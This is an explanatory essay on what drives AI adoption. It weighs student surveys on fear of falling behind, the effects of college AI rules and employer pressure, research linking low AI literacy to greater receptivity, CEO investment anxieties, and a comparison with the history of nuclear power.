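Students may use AI because they think everyone else does. Martínez Moreno, Christen and Bernstein (2026), in *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?*, asked 926 students at the University of Zurich about an imaginary AI study companion that would help them throughout their degree. 58% said they would feel compelled to use it if other students were gaining an advantage from it, 24% said they would not, and 18% were unsure.

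But only 27% believed that users really would have an advantage, while 28% did not and 45% were unsure. Students had to assume an advantage when answering the question about feeling compelled, so their answers show that fear of falling behind could make many of them adopt a tool, but not that it explains why they use AI now. The survey also dates from April 2024, when 97% of these students had already tried AI, and the companion it described did not exist. Even so, students were fairly willing to use the companion, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale. When they described its benefits in their own words, they used the word "time" most.

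An earlier survey at Middlebury, run from December 2024 to February 2025, asked students about real tools. Contractor and Reyes (2026) analysed 634 responses in *Generative AI in Higher Education*. More than 80% of students used AI for their studies. On average, students thought that 65.2% of their classmates used it regularly, slightly above the 61.6% that Contractor and Reyes give as the true figure.

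The size of this error depends on what "regularly" means. Contractor and Reyes count anyone who uses AI at least a few times a month. In their breakdown by frequency, that group is 59% of students, so the gap could be six points instead of four. If students took "regularly" to mean every week, the true figure was about 37%, and they overestimated their classmates' use by 28 points. A student who believes that two-thirds of the class uses AI every week has more reason to feel left behind than one who knows the share is closer to a third.

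Some Middlebury students did describe a competition, complaining that those who obey a ban on AI fall behind classmates who secretly ignore it. They said a ban creates a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by breaking a rule but everyone would do better if all kept to it. Contractor and Reyes suggest that permissive rules could also set off an "arms race", but they did not test this. While 69% of students thought AI improved their understanding, only 38% thought it improved their grades, where falling behind would be most obvious. These figures fit better with students using AI because it is useful than because they fear falling behind, unless they feel they need it just to keep the grades they have.

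Fear of falling behind can also be about work. In Gallup's survey, 52% of school pupils thought they would need to know how to use AI for college or other later study, up from 47% a year earlier, and 48% thought they would need to in their careers. These pupils may learn to use AI because they expect to need it, whether or not they enjoy it.

### Whether teachers and employers require it

Colleges seem to discourage AI more often than they require it. Axios reports a Gallup survey in which 42% of American college students said their college discouraged its use and another 11% said it was banned. Only 28% of the school pupils in Gallup's other survey said their school gave them AI tools for schoolwork. At Middlebury, only one student in ten knew that the college provided free access to Microsoft's Copilot, so the college can't have promoted it much.

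Rules do seem to reduce use, however. Contractor and Reyes found that 52.5% of students said they were likely to use AI in a class with no restrictions, compared with 13.4% in a class that banned it. The students answered these questions one after another, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast. A Norwegian experiment that they cite avoided this by showing each student only one policy, and a ban still lowered intended use by about 29 points. Both studies relied on what students said they would do, and students who intend to break a rule may not admit it.

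Employers push harder in the other direction, toward using AI. According to Fortune (2026), some give workers cash bonuses for adopting AI, track how much they use it, and count enthusiasm for it in performance reviews. A worker whose review depends on enthusiasm has good reason to use AI and to hide any dislike of it. This could help explain why 41% of employed under-30s in one survey use chatbots at work even though 69% of young workers in Gallup's survey trust work done without AI more than work done with it. Neither survey measured how many use AI because their employer insists.

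Young people who use AI daily are much less angry about it than those who never use it. This suggests that pressure isn't the main reason for heavy use, because if it were, we would expect many of the heaviest users to resent AI. Some people surely use it under pressure, but they are probably a minority of daily users.

### People who know less about AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. They measured *AI literacy*, meaning what people actually know about AI, mostly with multiple-choice tests, and compared the scores with people's willingness to use it.

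One study gave 234 American undergraduates a 25-question test and asked how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Willingness to use AI was about 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, or about half a point lower for ten. About 42% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the significance of the result.

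In another of the studies, with 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more afraid of its effect on humanity and thought it less capable, but they were still slightly more interested in using it. The link between low knowledge and interest grew stronger once Tully and colleagues allowed for these differences in fear and perceived capability. This suggests that fear and doubt reduced people's interest a little, though something else more than offset the effect.

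Tully and colleagues think people who knew less about AI were keener to use it because it seemed magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot produces a poem may feel awe, while someone who knows about training data sees pattern matching. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, people who knew more were keener. If the magic explanation is right, grand promises should work best on the people who know least, as the sociology of expectations also predicts for outsiders. But nobody in these studies heard a promise about AI's future, so the studies can't show that hype creates the awe. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) includes a discussion question about where marketers should stop creating excitement and start worrying about misleading people.

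The finding is weaker for chatbots than for other AI tools. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the one study that asked people what they had actually used in the past six months, which had 401 participants. Tully and colleagues had averaged use across five kinds of tool, including image generators, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced their result, then separated the tools. People who scored one standard deviation higher in AI literacy had about a third lower odds of having tried a given tool other than a writing assistant. For writing assistants, the link was not statistically significant after adjusting for age, income and similar factors, but it was significant with the controls that Tully and colleagues had used.

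This reanalysis doesn't affect the study of undergraduates, which was about a chatbot and schoolwork. But those students only said what they would do, and records of real use by subject suggest the opposite. At Middlebury, 87% of students in the natural sciences, including computer science and mathematics, used AI, compared with 54% in literature. In Zurich, students of business, economics and informatics were the most willing to adopt the study companion. Computing students presumably know more about AI than literature students, but AI may also be more useful for their assignments, and that difference could easily hide a modest effect of knowledge.

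### Why attitudes don't reveal what causes use

Whether fear seems to slow the use of AI depends on the comparison. Young people who like AI more also use it more, so dislike seems to keep people away. Comparing age groups suggests the reverse, since people under 30 are the gloomiest about AI and also among its heaviest users. Over time, young people's hope about AI fell sharply while their use held steady or rose, which suggests that mood hardly matters.

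Attitudes toward AI may shape use, use may shape attitudes, and both can happen at once. People who come to hate AI may also stop using it, which would leave users with a more favorable view on average even if nobody's opinion had improved. Some differences between people affect both attitude and use. At Middlebury, 89% of men used AI compared with 78% of women, and men were also more likely to think it helped them learn.

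None of these comparisons shows how much more young people would use AI, if at all, if they felt better about it. The share of under-30s who use chatbots, now 66%, might be 75%, or it might be the same. An information experiment that recorded people's use for months could help to show which. Contractor and Reyes's experiment came closer to testing the reverse, whether using AI changes how people feel about it. It gave randomly chosen students access to AI, and they rated the learning task as 11% more enjoyable than those without it did. But students can enjoy studying with ChatGPT for an hour and still think that AI will ruin the job market.

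### Companies that spend before they know it works

Chief executives describe a fear of falling behind much like the students'. In a survey for Cisco, which sells networking equipment, 65% of chief executives worried that they were investing too little in AI, up from 53% a year before, according to UC Today's *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They're Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that half of 640 chief executives thought their job stability depended on getting AI right by 2026. Companies in that survey planned to keep investing even if the year's projects did not pay off, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026).

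In its *2025 CEO study* (2025), IBM asked most directly whether this fear affects spending. It surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025, and 64% said the risk of falling behind made them invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The question was about technologies in general, so the answers may not all be about AI.

Some of this fear may come from overestimating competitors. In a survey of 900 chief executives for the AI software company Dataiku, 56% believed their competitors had stronger AI strategies, according to Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs*. That is only slightly more than the share of companies that must be behind their typical competitor, which is about half. All of these surveys also come from firms that sell AI, related equipment or advice about it, and anxious executives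 are more likely to buy from them.

The executives who feel this urgency mostly don't use AI much themselves. Fortune describes a survey of more than 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by the economist Nicholas Bloom and 12 colleagues. Nearly 70% used AI at work for less than an hour a week, including 28% who never used it. This can be consistent with their urgency, since an executive who spends the day in meetings may reasonably think that the accountants need AI more.

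Their staff don't seem to use it very much either. IBM's *Only 25% of workers are using AI* (2026) reports that a quarter of workers use AI regularly in their jobs, though 86% of chief executives think their people are ready for it. The 25% figure comes from a survey of chief executives, who may not know what their staff do. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work, including those who did so only occasionally. But use is growing quickly. Gallup's report cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that the share of American work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7% in 2025. In a 40-hour week, that is about 1.6 hours rising to 2.3, averaged over all workers.

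In IBM's 2025 survey, chief executives said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and only 16% had spread across the whole company. AI has improved a great deal since then, so newer projects may do better. Fear of missing out seems to speed up spending more than use, because a chief executive can approve a budget in a day but can't ensure that employees find the tools useful. Nobody knows how much these companies would have spent without that fear, though, and many would surely have bought AI anyway.

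### Nuclear power as a comparison

Nuclear power also began with a promise of abundance and later met widespread fear. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected famine to end and people to live much longer as medicine overcame disease. These predictions closely resemble the promises made about AI. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 strengthened opposition to nuclear power.

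In the United States, orders for new nuclear reactors had collapsed by the mid-1970s, several years before the Three Mile Island accident, so fear doesn't explain the collapse very well. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than power companies had planned for, borrowing was expensive, and reactors cost far more to build than their promoters had said. But cost and fear are hard to separate, because stricter safety rules and slower licensing accounted for some of the extra cost, and public worry was one reason for both.

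Fear had a more direct effect in some other countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl. Germany closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima and its last three in 2023. But Chernobyl did not have the same effect everywhere, as France went on building reactors after it.

Fear should slow AI most where other people's permission matters. Opponents have many chances to stop a nuclear reactor because it needs billions of dollars, a site, a licence and years of construction. The data centres that run AI also need land, electricity and planning approval. But a student needs only a phone to use a chatbot, and no neighbour or government has to agree first. Someone could campaign against a data centre in their town and still use ChatGPT.
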